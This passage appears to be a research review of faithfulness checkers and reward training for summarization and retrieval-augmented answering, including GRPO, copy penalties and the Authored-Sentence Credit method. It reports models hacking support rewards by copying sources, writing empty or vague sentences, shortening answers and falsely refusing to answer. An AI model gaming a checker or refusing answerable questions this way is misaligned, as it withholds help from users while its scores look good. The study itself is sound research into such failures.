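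Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, used GPT-4o to paraphrase summaries of long documents while keeping their meaning. AlignScore, which uses a model trained partly on entailment data, dropped sharply for paraphrased legal summaries. MiniCheck's scores barely changed, although the model tested was one of the MiniCheck models that Godbole and Jia had found to be biased.

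The two studies may have tested different things. The original summaries in Mujahid and colleagues' study were human-written and may have contained little copied text. Godbole and Jia compared different claims, and those with little overlap with the source may also have required more inference. If so, part of the apparent bias against new wording is difficulty with inference.

Researchers now often use a general language model as the judge and give it written instructions. Zhang and colleagues told their judges that paraphrasing was acceptable, but also instructed them, "when in doubt, label the sentence as not faithful." A copied sentence leaves little room for doubt, so this rule probably penalizes paraphrases more.

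Studies of these judges in 2026 have looked mainly at other biases. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) measures whether judges favor a summary because of its position, its length or the model that wrote it. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine fairly small models choose between human-written and machine-written summaries of similar length. Most chose the machine's summary more often when it shared fewer words with the human one. The researchers measured overlap with the human summary, not with the source, so the result does not show whether the judges favored copying from the source.

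Liu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence against a strong bias. They also used their five models as judges, and the models rated the human-written summaries as more faithful even though their wording was more varied. A direct test would give judges a copied and a paraphrased version of the same correct sentence. Neither Fang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues ran such a test.

### Training on an entailment score

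In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) tested an entailment score as the reward for training a summarization model. They started with an 11-billion-parameter model trained to imitate XSum's summaries, then trained it further using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for drifting from that starting point. The reward was the logarithm of an entailment classifier's probability that the article supported the summary.

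Rewarding the logarithm of the probability, rather than the probability itself, penalizes errors more heavily relative to paraphrasing. With the invented probabilities from the bridge example, the copy scores 0.09 points higher than the correct paraphrase under either reward, but the correct paraphrase's lead over the false one grows from 0.75 to about 1.8 points.

Roit and colleagues trained two versions of their model, one with a light KL penalty and one with a penalty twice as heavy. The second version also chose its words less randomly. People judged 100 summaries from each version.

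| Measure on XSum | Before | Light penalty | Heavier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the classifier | 63.9% | 94.7% | 83.2% |
| Judged fully supported by people | 27.3% | 56.6% | 39.0% |
| Judged to contain the important points | 61.6% | 78.0% | 70.6% |
| Judged concise | 35.0% | 61.0% | 45.3% |
| Coverage | 68.9% | 75.0% | 72.1% |
| Density | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 17.7 | 20.1 |

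With the light penalty, the classifier's acceptance rate rose by 31 points and people's by 29, so most of the gain was real. But people were much stricter than the classifier. They found unsupported content in 39 of the 100 summaries, and the classifier had accepted most of those 39. The unsupported content was usually a small addition, such as a name, a number or a job title. One summary called a man the Irish ambassador, which was true but not in the article.

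Copying increased only slightly. Dividing density by coverage gives the typical length of a copied fragment, with longer fragments counting for more. This length rose from 1.1 to 1.3 words, so most of the copied material was still single words. Roit and colleagues took the higher coverage as a sign that the model was inventing less, since invented details often use words that are not in the article.

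The model avoided many errors by leaving out details. The researchers examined 60 summaries for which the classifier's label changed during training, mostly from unsupported to supported. In 27, the model had dropped a detail, such as "on suspicion of manslaughter" in a report of two arrests. In 13, it had used a vaguer description, such as "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida."

People thought the large model's summaries had improved, but a much smaller model, with 220 million parameters, left out too much. It learned to write summaries about half as long as the references, which Roit and colleagues describe as hacking the reward. A score based only on what a summary contains cannot penalize omissions. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026), which checks AI-written briefings against motor-racing data, therefore also measures the share of relevant facts that a briefing states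 correctly.

The large model may have copied so little because of the model it started from. A model trained on XSum rarely copies long passages, and a KL penalty lowers the reward for making a rare behavior common. The results on Reddit posts fit this explanation only in part. There, the starting model already copied more, with a density of 3.86, but training raised this only to 4.14. The classifier had accepted 94% of that model's summaries before training, so copying more could have raised its reward only slightly. When Roit and colleagues tested the Reddit-trained model on news articles, its density was slightly lower after the reward training (5.32) than before (5.50).

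Summaries contained less copying after training with an earlier entailment reward. In *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, Pasunuru and Bansal (2018) checked whether each sentence of a summary followed from the human-written reference instead of the source. A sentence copied from the article earned a high score only if the reference supported it. They also multiplied the score by the summary's length relative to the reference, to keep very short summaries from scoring too well. After training, the share of four-word sequences in the summaries that did not appear in the article rose from 8.8% to 10.3%. But training on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the reference, raised it to 10.2%, so the entailment check may not have been the cause.

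## Answers from retrieved documents trained on a support score

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches passages that seem relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer from them. AI search engines and many assistants work this way. A checker can compare every sentence of the answer with the passages, and developers can use the result as a training reward.

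Roit and colleagues' entailment reward made one-sentence summaries more faithful with little extra copying. A similar reward increased copying much more in longer answers, in experiments that Pham and colleagues published in October 2026. Their prompt told the models to answer "in your own words," but after training, one model took nearly three-quarters of its words from the retrieved passages.

### The reward and the share of copied sentences

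The reward, $R$, is the share of an answer's sentences that a checker marks as supported. If four of five sentences pass, the answer scores 0.8.

To see what copying adds, divide the sentences into copied ones, with at least half of their words in copied runs of five or more, and authored ones. Let $\rho$ be the share of sentences that are copied, $s_c$ the share of copied sentences that the checker supports, and $s_a$ the same share for authored sentences. Copied sentences contribute $\rho s_c$ to the reward and authored sentences contribute $(1-\rho)s_a$, so

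$$R = \rho s_c + (1-\rho)s_a = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

If copied sentences pass more often than authored ones, the reward rises in a straight line with $\rho$.

Human labels let us roughly estimate the slope of the line. RAGTruth is a collection of model-written answers in which people marked the unsupported parts. Pham and colleagues sorted its 131,087 sentences into copied and authored, and found errors in 1.9% of the copied ones and 12.2% of the authored ones. That makes $s_c$ 0.981 and $s_a$ 0.878. A model that copies 20% of its sentences then scores 0.878 + 0.2 × 0.103, or about 0.90. A model that copies 80% scores about 0.96, although its authored sentences are no more accurate.

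The checker used for the reward, a member of the MiniCheck family, rejected authored sentences 1.8 to 8.1 times as often as copied ones, depending on the model and the dataset. Some of this gap could come from the checker, since checkers for summaries tend to reject correct paraphrases. Most of it seems to reflect real errors, because people found errors 6.4 times as often in authored sentences as in copied ones.

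The checker also favored authored sentences that stayed close to the source, accepting 91% of those most similar to a passage sentence and 75% of those least similar. In RAGTruth's human labels, the error rate similarly fell from 13.7% in the tenth of sentences with the least copied text to 0.6% in the tenth with the most.

The reward favors copying even before training. Pham and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question from four untrained models and picked the one with the highest reward. For every model and dataset, the picked answers contained more copied text than the average answer.

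### Training on the reward

The training algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second network, the value model, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces that estimate with the mean reward of a group of answers to the same prompt, as *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) explains. Here the model wrote eight answers to each question, and each answer $i$ received an advantage

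$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Pham and colleagues trained on 3,689 questions from RAGTruth and ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for longer answers. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on separate ASQA questions. Exact match is the percentage of ASQA's short correct answers that appear in the model's text. An empty sentence is one that the checker accepts when given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The table gives empty sentences as a share of supported authored sentences.

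| Training | Reward | Words copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with a copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |
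| DPO, pairs with equal copying | 90.4 | 44.9% | 60 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 43.8 |

Under plain GRPO, the reward nearly reached its maximum of 100 while the answers got worse. They shrank from 74 words to 14, and 81% contained no sentence the model had written itself. Exact match fell by 18 points, at least partly because such short answers leave out much of what the question asks for.

Brevity can raise a faithfulness score on its own. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) describes a test in which a model answered 50 questions three times, once in a single short sentence, once without guidance on length and once in detail. GPT-5.1 gave the one-sentence answers higher faithfulness scores than the detailed ones, but after a statistical adjustment for length, the detailed answers scored higher. Some of Qwen3.5-9B's gain in reward may therefore have come from writing shorter answers.

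With the same training, Llama-3.1-8B's share of copied words instead fell from 45.5% to 4.6%, and it came to write vague sentences like "A film was made." The checker accepted nearly all of them, for a reward of 99.8, but exact match dropped from 35.2 to 0.5. Copying is therefore only one easy way to earn a high reward from a checker, and a model may find another.

Copying also increased under direct preference optimization (DPO), which trained the model on pairs of answers it had written before training, to prefer the one with the higher reward. Pham and colleagues then used only pairs in which the two answers had almost the same share of copied words. Copying still rose, from 38.8% to 44.9%, perhaps because the better-supported answers were still closer to the wording of the passages.

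### How GRPO treats copied and authored sentences

GRPO gives every word of an answer the same advantage, so it makes good sentences in low-scoring answers less likely and useless sentences in high-scoring answers more likely.

Suppose someone asks what happened to the harbor bridge, and the model writes two answers. Answer A consists of the copied sentence from the bridge example and the empty sentence "Something happened to the harbor bridge." Answer B consists of the correct paraphrase and the paraphrase with an error. Both sentences of answer A pass the checker, so its reward is 1. Only one sentence of answer B passes, so its reward is 0.5. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25, which gives answer A an advantage of +1 and answer B −1. GRPO therefore makes the copied sentence and the empty one more likely. It also makes the correct paraphrase less likely, because it is in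 the same answer as a false sentence.

The model could also have raised answer B's reward to 1 by leaving out the false sentence, which is often sensible when a writer is unsure of a claim. But the reward does not fall if the model also leaves out true sentences, as long as the remaining ones pass.

Pham and colleagues measured the effect on about 150,000 sentences from the untrained models. They left out answers whose reward equaled the group's mean, since GRPO does not change those. In the remaining answers, GRPO would raise the likelihood of 72.0% of copied sentences, 75.5% of authored sentences that were supported and not empty, 58.8% of empty sentences, and 20.7% of unsupported ones.

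Copying is the safer choice on average, even though these numbers seem to favor careful writing slightly. A model cannot be sure in advance that a sentence it writes itself will pass. GRPO would make about 61% of the model's own sentences more likely, counting all three kinds together, compared with 72% of copied sentences.

### Penalties that led to empty answers and refusals

A KL penalty, the usual way to discourage a model from drifting from its starting point, kept Qwen3.5-9B's copying on ASQA at 39%. However, the model's answers became shorter and less informative, and its refusal rate rose from 6.1% to 14.7%.

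The copy penalty was more direct. Pham and colleagues subtracted $\lambda c$ from the reward, where $c$ is the share of an answer's words that are copied. They set $\lambda$ to 0.071, the difference in support between copied and authored sentences in the model's own answers to the training questions. In theory, this cancels the benefit of copying. The share of copied words fell to 11.8%, but the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions.

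The reward stayed at 92.0, so the checker must have accepted most of these refusals. A refusal such as "The provided passages do not contain the answer to this question" copies nothing and makes no claim about the subject, but it was often false. Across all the models and datasets, when a model trained with the copy penalty refused, an AI judge found that the passages at least partly answered the question in 47% of cases.

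The division by $\sigma$ is one likely reason that a penalty of at most 0.071 could change a model's behavior so much. If two answers are both fully supported and only one of them copies, their rewards differ only by the penalty. If 40% of the copying answer's words are copied, its reward is 0.972 instead of 1, yet the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if one answer had been entirely supported and the other entirely false. *Multi-Reward Hacking* describes a variant, Dr.GRPO, that omits the division and so might soften this effect.

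The results varied between models. Averaged over five datasets, the copy penalty led Qwen3.5-9B to refuse 80% of questions and Qwen3.5-4B to refuse 28%. The two Llama models refused only about 7% but wrote shorter answers. The KL penalty worked worst on Qwen3.5-4B, which refused 44% of questions. It worked fairly well on Llama-3.1-8B, where copying rose by only three points, length and refusals hardly changed, and the error rate of authored sentences fell from 17.9% to 12.5%.

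Pham and colleagues also tested only one strength of each penalty. They argue that no other KL setting would help, because the best policy under the penalty favors a higher reward at any strength, and a stronger penalty reduces the gains along with the copying. Those reasons are correct, but some intermediate strength might still give an acceptable balance for a particular model. Their experiments show only that the standard settings are unreliable.

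### Authored-Sentence Credit

Pham and colleagues propose a method called Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), which scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

- **Copying.** The sentence counts as authored, not copied.
- **Emptiness.** The checker does not accept the sentence when it sees only the question.
- **Support.** The checker accepts the sentence when it sees the passages.

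A sentence that fails any test earns zero. For a sentence that passes all three, the credit depends on $p$, the checker's probability that the passages support it:

$$\phi(p) = 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

The credit rises from 0 when the checker's probability is 0.5 to 0.26 at 0.6, 0.85 at 0.9 and 1 at certainty. Pass-or-fail credit would be the same for a sentence that barely passes and one that the checker rates as certain.

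ASC also changes the comparison by pooling the sentences of all eight answers. It subtracts the pool's mean credit from each sentence's credit and divides by the standard deviation. Every word in a sentence receives the resulting advantage. With the invented probability of 0.90 for the correct paraphrase, the results for the two answers about the bridge are as follows.

| Sentence | Answer | Advantage under GRPO | Credit under ASC | Advantage under ASC |
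|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied sentence | A | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| "Something happened to the harbor bridge." | A | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Correct paraphrase | B | −1 | 0.85 | +1.73 |
| Paraphrase with an error | B | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |

Now only the correct paraphrase becomes more likely. Refusing doesn't help, because a refusal fails the emptiness test if the checker accepts it given only the question, and fails the support test if the passages don't support it.

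The table also shows that ASC treats the copied sentence exactly like the false one, although a reader would be much better off with the copy. This makes ASC a poor fit for applications that need the source's exact words. It also conflicts with methods that reward copying on purpose, such as that of Long and colleagues.

### Fewer errors and more original sentences

Pham and colleagues trained four models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and tested each on five datasets, three of which were not used in training. They also trained the models with a "sentence reward," which compares individual sentences as ASC does but gives full credit to any supported sentence, even a copied or empty one. To avoid judging the models with the checker they had trained on, the researchers used Gemma-4-31B to find errors and a second checker to count supported sentences.

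The table gives averages over the five datasets for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Training | Errors in authored sentences | Supported authored sentences per answer | Words copied | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 4.9% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| GRPO with a copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.16 | 30.9% | 11.8% |
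| ASC | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 0.2% |

Across the 20 combinations of model and dataset, ASC cut the error rate of authored sentences by a median of 38%, and the models wrote 46% more supported sentences of their own. The other methods cut the error rate by 31% to 36%, but with them the models copied more, wrote less or refused more often.

ASC's advantage in accuracy depends on how strictly one counts these side effects. Pham and colleagues disqualify a result if copying, empty answers or refusals rise by more than three percentage points, or if answers become more than 15% shorter. Under this rule, ASC has the lowest remaining error rate in 18 of the 20 combinations, but raising the three-point limit to ten reduces that to 8. The sentence reward accounts for most of the difference, since it typically raised copying by 3.8 points, which is over the first limit but well under the second. On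 Llama-3.2-3B, the sentence reward's average error rate was 14.7%, compared with 16.1% for ASC.

The number of supported authored sentences per answer is stronger evidence for ASC because it does not depend on a cutoff. In 19 of the 20 combinations, no method with a lower error rate than ASC produced as many of these sentences.

Two human annotators also checked sentences without knowing which model had written them. They read one randomly chosen authored sentence from each of two versions of Llama-3.1-8B for 250 questions from ELI5, a dataset of everyday questions that ask for an explanation. They judged 33.2% of the untrained model's sentences unsupported, compared with 24.8% after ASC, a reduction of about a quarter. With Gemma as the automatic judge, the reduction for the same model and dataset was 38%, so automatic judging may overstate the benefit somewhat.

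### Judging whole answers

More reliable sentences do not necessarily make a better answer. In 75 comparisons, the annotators preferred the ASC answer 22 times and the untrained model's answer 12 times, and called the other 41 ties. Two AI judges, Gemma and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, rated the answers about equally good, giving ASC win rates of 51.0% and 49.1%. Both judges preferred the untrained models' answers to those of the models trained with a KL or copy penalty, even though the penalized models had earned higher rewards.

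Before using the judges, Pham and colleagues tested them directly for copying bias, which the studies of summary judges had not done. They gave each judge 404 pairs of answers with the same content, one taken verbatim from a passage and one in a model's own words. They told the judges that quoting was neither a merit nor a fault. Gemma preferred the copied version 47.2% of the time, close to an even split, but Mistral preferred it 62.9% of the time. Using a judge like Mistral as the reward would probably encourage copying, even if the judge were told not to favor it.

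In further tests on Qwen3.5-9B, removing ASC's copy test raised the share of copied words from 22.2% to 33.3%, above the untrained model's 28.1%. Removing the emptiness test raised the error rate on ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists, from 3.7% to 7.5%.

In another version, the researchers kept the three tests but went back to one advantage for the whole answer. The error rate rose on four of the five datasets, but copying stayed below the untrained model's level, at 25.1%. The sentence reward, which compares sentences without a copy test, raised copying to 30.9%. Refusing credit for copied sentences therefore seems to account for most of the reduction in copying, while comparing individual sentences mainly improves accuracy.

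### Paraphrases, refusals and irrelevant sentences

The copy test only matches strings, so a close paraphrase passes it, and a model could in principle pass by changing one word in every five. Pham and colleagues checked for such near-copies and found fewer after ASC training than before in 17 of the 20 combinations. However, they trained for only one pass through the questions, and longer training might still lead a model to make small substitutions.

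The largest model tested had 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Each competing method had only one training run per model, so chance differences between runs may have affected the comparison. ASC had one to three runs per model, and the error rate fell on all five datasets in every run.

Models trained with ASC also tend to answer when they should refuse. The untrained models' refusals were usually correct, since Gemma judged that the passages lacked the answer in 85% of those cases. After ASC training, the models answered most of these questions. In 181 comparisons on such questions, also judged by Gemma, ASC's win rate against the refusals was only 32%. ASC does not reward correct refusals, and Pham and colleagues suggest combining it with a reward that does.

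None of the three tests measures whether a sentence is relevant. In one published example, the question is about the tax rate on lottery winnings in California. The passage states that California does not tax winnings from its own lottery, but the model trained with a KL penalty replied that the passages did not contain the answer. The ASC model answered correctly, then added that jackpots are paid over 30 years, which is accurate and original but irrelevant to the question.

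Experiments on a related reward suggest that training can make this worse. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) rewarded a model for the share of factual claims in its answers that were correct. That share rose by 24.7 points, but a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Adding a reward for detail lowered this win rate to 36.9%, because the model filled its answers with true but general statements. Adding a reward for relevance instead raised the win rate to 54.4%, and the share of correct claims was still 23.1 points higher than before training.

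### Results from other groups

No other group appears to have repeated these experiments yet. Several have tested similar rewards, with results that partly agree.

In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models on short questions about a supplied text. The reward was 1 if the answer exactly matched the correct one and 0 otherwise. This rewarded correctness rather than support, but the correct answers were short phrases that usually appeared in the text, so copying a phrase was a good strategy during training. The trained models then tended to copy fragments of the text even when the task called for a long answer. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, GPT-4o's rating of long answers fell from 64.3 to 23.5.

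Si and colleagues avoided the problem by rewarding long answers indirectly. They replaced the original text with the model's own long answer and tested whether the model could still answer the short question correctly. A long answer that copied the entire text would pass, so they also tried a reward based on length to discourage copying. It made no significant difference to performance. Copying may never have become common under the indirect reward, but the researchers judged the change by task performance, which can stay high even if a model copies.

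Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Copy Less, Ground More*, a study of the reasoning that models write before answering questions about very long inputs. In addition to correct answers, they rewarded three-token sequences that also appeared in the relevant parts of the input. With this added reward, a 35-billion-parameter model's reasoning became more than twice as long on one test and 46% longer on another, and its average accuracy fell from 80.2% to 78.5%. Copying rose by only about one percentage point, so the longer reasoning may have reduced accuracy more than the copying did.

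Penalizing overlap with irrelevant parts of the input did not work by itself either. In a 9-billion-parameter model, adding the penalty to a reward for correct answers lowered average accuracy from 78.5% to 72.0%. Adding the reward for relevant overlap as well raised it to 81.3%. Fang, Shen and colleagues conclude that copying is harmful when it is indiscriminate. In most of the models they examined, the reasoning that preceded correct answers copied more selectively from the relevant parts. These results are a reason for caution about ASC's rule that copied sentences never earn credit, at least for a model's working notes.

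*CTRL-RAG* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the checker with the model's own probabilities. Its reward measures how much the supporting document raises the probability the model gives to an answer. An empty sentence gets little reward because the document barely changes its probability, but a copied sentence can get a lot because the document makes its exact wording much easier to predict.

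The researchers saw that a model could inflate this reward by repeating material from the documents, so they divided the reward by the square root of the answer's length. This reduces the incentive but doesn't remove it, because if every word adds the same amount, an answer four times as long still earns twice the reward. They also multiplied the reward by a score for correctness, so a wrong answer earns nothing however closely it follows the documents.

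A correctness reward may also explain the most favorable result. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a model that searches for information in several steps. They rewarded both correct final answers and reasoning that followed from the retrieved text. The model's reasoning was about 14% more faithful to the retrieved text than that of a similar model trained only for correct answers, and its answers were more accurate. None of their faithfulness measures counts copied text, so the model may have copied more as well. But it could not earn the full reward by copying alone, because it still had to answer correctly.

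## Training models to quote their sources on purpose

Unlike Pham and colleagues, who treat copying as a flaw in the reward, Long and colleagues treat it as the goal. They trained a model called CopyPasteLLM to build its answers from the source's own sentences. They argue that copying a passage avoids the distortion that rewording can introduce, and that copied text is easy to check.

They started with RAGTruth, in which six models each answered 839 of the questions. Annotators marked fewer words as unsupported in answers from the models that copied more and in longer runs. Six models are a small sample, and they differ in many ways besides copying. But Pham and colleagues found a similar pattern in the sentence-level labels from the same collection.

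### From prompts to a trained model

Long and colleagues first tried three ways of prompting a model to copy. CP-Order picks relevant sentences from the source and arranges them in a sensible order. CP-Link does the same but lets the model write transitions of up to 15 words between them. CP-Refine gives the model more freedom. One copy of the model writes an answer, a second criticizes it, and the first revises it, for up to five rounds or until a copying score reaches 0.99. The score is

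$$\sigma = 0.6\,\kappa + \min\left(\frac{\delta^{1/4}}{4},\ 0.4\right)$$

where $\kappa$ is coverage and $\delta$ is density. In the bridge example, the copied sentence scores 1.0 and the correct paraphrase about 0.6. Since density can contribute at most 0.4, an answer needs a coverage of at least 98% to reach the target.

The table shows results for DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, averaged over three datasets. It also includes the fluency of the much smaller Mistral-7B for comparison. The support score averages the scores from two checkers, MiniCheck and AlignScore. A language model also compared pairs of answers and picked the one with fewer distorted facts or false connections. A higher rating means an answer won more of these comparisons. Perplexity measures how hard the text is for GPT-2 to predict, and a lower value is supposed to indicate more fluent writing.

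| Prompt | Support score | Judge's rating | Perplexity | Perplexity, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer strictly from the source | 71.9 | 1477 | 42.6 | 26.8 |
| The same, with citations | 74.6 | 1477 | 31.3 | 18.8 |
| CP-Order | 91.0 | 1573 | 40.3 | 47.3 |
| CP-Link | 80.5 | 1390 | 32.8 | 52.8 |
| CP-Refine | 88.9 | 1583 | 26.1 | 21.0 |

CP-Refine did well on all three measures. The stricter methods made Mistral-7B's answers much less fluent as measured by perplexity, which is only a stand-in for readability. No human readers rated the answers.

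The support scores are weak evidence that copying made the answers more accurate, because both checkers can score correct paraphrases too low. The scores can also be very misleading. The checkers scored CP-Link almost nine points above the ordinary prompt, but the judge ranked it last. The judge also rated CP-Link below the ordinary prompt for two of the other three models. Even when every copied sentence is accurate, the transition between two of them may add a connection that isn't in the source.

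For the second stage, Long and colleagues collected six answers to each of 365 questions, three from the copying prompts and three from ordinary ones. They filtered the answers with the same two checkers and with tests of copying, relevance and fluency, then used the judge to rank the answers that passed. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train smaller models to prefer the best copied answer, with about five pairs per question. Where the correct answer was known, they added it to the end of the preferred response and added a wrong answer to the other copied responses.

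### Obedience to a false passage

Long and colleagues' main result comes from FaithEval, which tests whether models stick to a supplied text. They used its counterfactual passages, which contradict well-known facts. *aiXamine* (2025) gives the example of a passage stating that wood is magnetic. CopyPasteLLM, built on Llama-3-8B, chose the passage's answer 92.8% of the time. The best competing method, *Context-DPO* (2024), reached 80.2% after training on 18,000 examples.

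Part of this lead probably comes from the choice of training questions. Of the 365 training questions, 241 came from the same part of FaithEval as the test, which used the remaining 759. Context-DPO had trained on another counterfactual test, ConFiQA, and averaged 89.8% over its three subsets, compared with CopyPasteLLM's 83.8%. Methods that had trained on neither test are a fairer comparison. The best of these averaged 77.1% on ConFiQA, so CopyPasteLLM seems to have learned something that carries over to new questions.

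These accuracy figures don't measure copying directly, because the models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter. When Long and colleagues had the models write out their reasoning and checked whether it contained the right answer, CopyPasteLLM scored 37.2% on FaithEval and Context-DPO 36.7%. The researchers note that FaithEval's long answers are hard to match exactly. CoCoLex, which pushes a model toward the source's words as it writes, copied 99% of its words from the source but scored only 17.9%. CopyPasteLLM copied 84%, in much shorter runs.

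Without the added answers, accuracy on ConFiQA often fell close to that of the untrained model. Training on ordinary answers instead of copied ones also gave worse results than the full method. Copying therefore seems to help, but much of the benefit depends on showing the model which conclusion to draw.

A model can also score well on these tests by giving wrong answers. *HalluLens* (2025) points out that FaithEval counts answers as correct when they agree with the passage, even if they are factually wrong. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, scored only 47.5% on the counterfactual part, and larger models often did worse than smaller ones. Users would want some of the answers that were marked as failures. For example, someone asking about magnets is better off with a model that contradicts a false passage, though this doesn't apply to someone asking about the rules of a fictional world.

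Long and colleagues also tested true passages. Averaged over three models and four sets of questions, accuracy rose from 90.3% to 95.7%. This is better evidence of practical value because the improvement didn't depend on accepting a falsehood. The gains were smaller where the evidence was unclear and a model may have had no decisive sentence to copy. On medical questions that experts had found easy to agree on, CopyPasteLLM raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 75.5% with the ordinary prompt to 86.9%. On questions that experts had first disagreed about, it rose only from 48.9% to 51.3%, and for Llama-3.1-8B it fell slightly.

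### Less reliance on the model's own knowledge

To see what training had changed, Long and colleagues ran the models with and without the passage. After training, the models gave less weight to words that reflected their own knowledge and more weight to words from the passage, and they did the latter earlier in their answers.

The researchers then mapped the model's internal states in two dimensions. The states associated with the passage's words were almost exactly where they had been before training, while those for the model's own knowledge had moved. They infer that training lowered the model's confidence in what it already knew, so that this knowledge competed less with the passage, and did not improve how the model processed the passage. This explanation is plausible, but such maps can distort distances, and nobody altered the states to see whether the answers would change.

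If the explanation is right, the method has a drawback when the source is wrong. If a leaflet misprints a dose, for example, the model's own knowledge may be the only thing in the system that could reveal the mistake. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their model can reproduce incorrect source material, and they recommend human oversight.

The tests of CopyPasteLLM also assume that the passage contains the answer. FaithEval includes questions that the passage does not answer, but the researchers did not use them. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) found that models tend to answer even when the supplied text is insufficient, and linked this to models drawing on knowledge from training. Weakening that knowledge might help a model recognize when to decline. But nearly all of CopyPasteLLM's training questions came with a known answer, which could encourage it to answer even when it should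 decline.

### Quotations as evidence for an answer

An older approach separates the answer from the quotation. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system with 280 billion parameters that searched the web, wrote an answer in its own words and added a supporting quotation. Once the model opened a quotation, the software allowed it to produce only text copied word for word from the source, so it could not invent a quotation.

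An exact quotation can still fail to support the claim next to it. Menick and colleagues therefore had people judge whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to show that it was true. The researchers trained a reward model on those judgments and used it both for reinforcement learning and to choose the best of many candidate answers. The best versions of the system met both standards on 80% of factual questions from Google searches and 67% of questions asking for an explanation. When the system declined to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, the figures rose to 90% and 80%.

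The reward model, like the human raters, saw the quotation without the rest of the document, so it was hard for either to notice a quotation taken out of context. The system also treated statements in its sources as true. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. On a set of questions designed to elicit false answers, people judged 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative.

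Some true statements have no suitable quotation to support them. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher." Supporting it would require a list of every president's occupations.

Researchers are still developing this approach. *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (2026) trains a model to attach a quotation to each requirement or risk it finds in a regulation. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to cite quotations from documents that include tables and images. By the end of training, the model cited about one more quotation per answer and left out less evidence. The correctness of its answers changed less than either of these measures.

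### What quotation costs readers

Tests of early AI search engines offer some evidence on whether readers like copied answers. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, put 1,450 queries to each of four services in early 2023. Thirty-four annotators rated how useful the answers seemed, on a scale of 1 to 5, and checked whether each citation supported its sentence. For supported sentences, the researchers also used BLEU, a word-overlap score, to measure how closely the wording matched the cited pages.

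| Service | Overlap with cited text | Citations that support their sentence | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 44.1 | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 30.0 | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 22.3 | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 28.6 | 63.6% | 4.62 |

Services with more accurate citations seemed less useful (a correlation of −0.96), and those that stayed closer to their sources had more accurate citations (0.80). Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains both results. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, the search results were mostly about biological evolution. Bing Chat copied from them anyway, so its citations were accurate but its answer did not address the question.

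However, each correlation is based on only four services, and the second depends on Bing Chat. Among the other three, perplexity.ai copied least and had the most accurate citations. The services also used different models and search systems, which could affect both accuracy and usefulness.

Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) made a more controlled comparison in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*. For each question, GPT-4 wrote an answer made up mostly of quotations from web pages, then rewrote it as a paraphrase that kept all the information, a condensed version that could drop details and draw conclusions, and a free version that could add material. The researchers also tested plain lists of source excerpts, GPT-4 answers with citations found afterward, and Google's Gemini. Thirty-one annotators evaluated the seven systems on 480 questions, including ordinary searches, medical questions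 and requests to explain something to a third grader.

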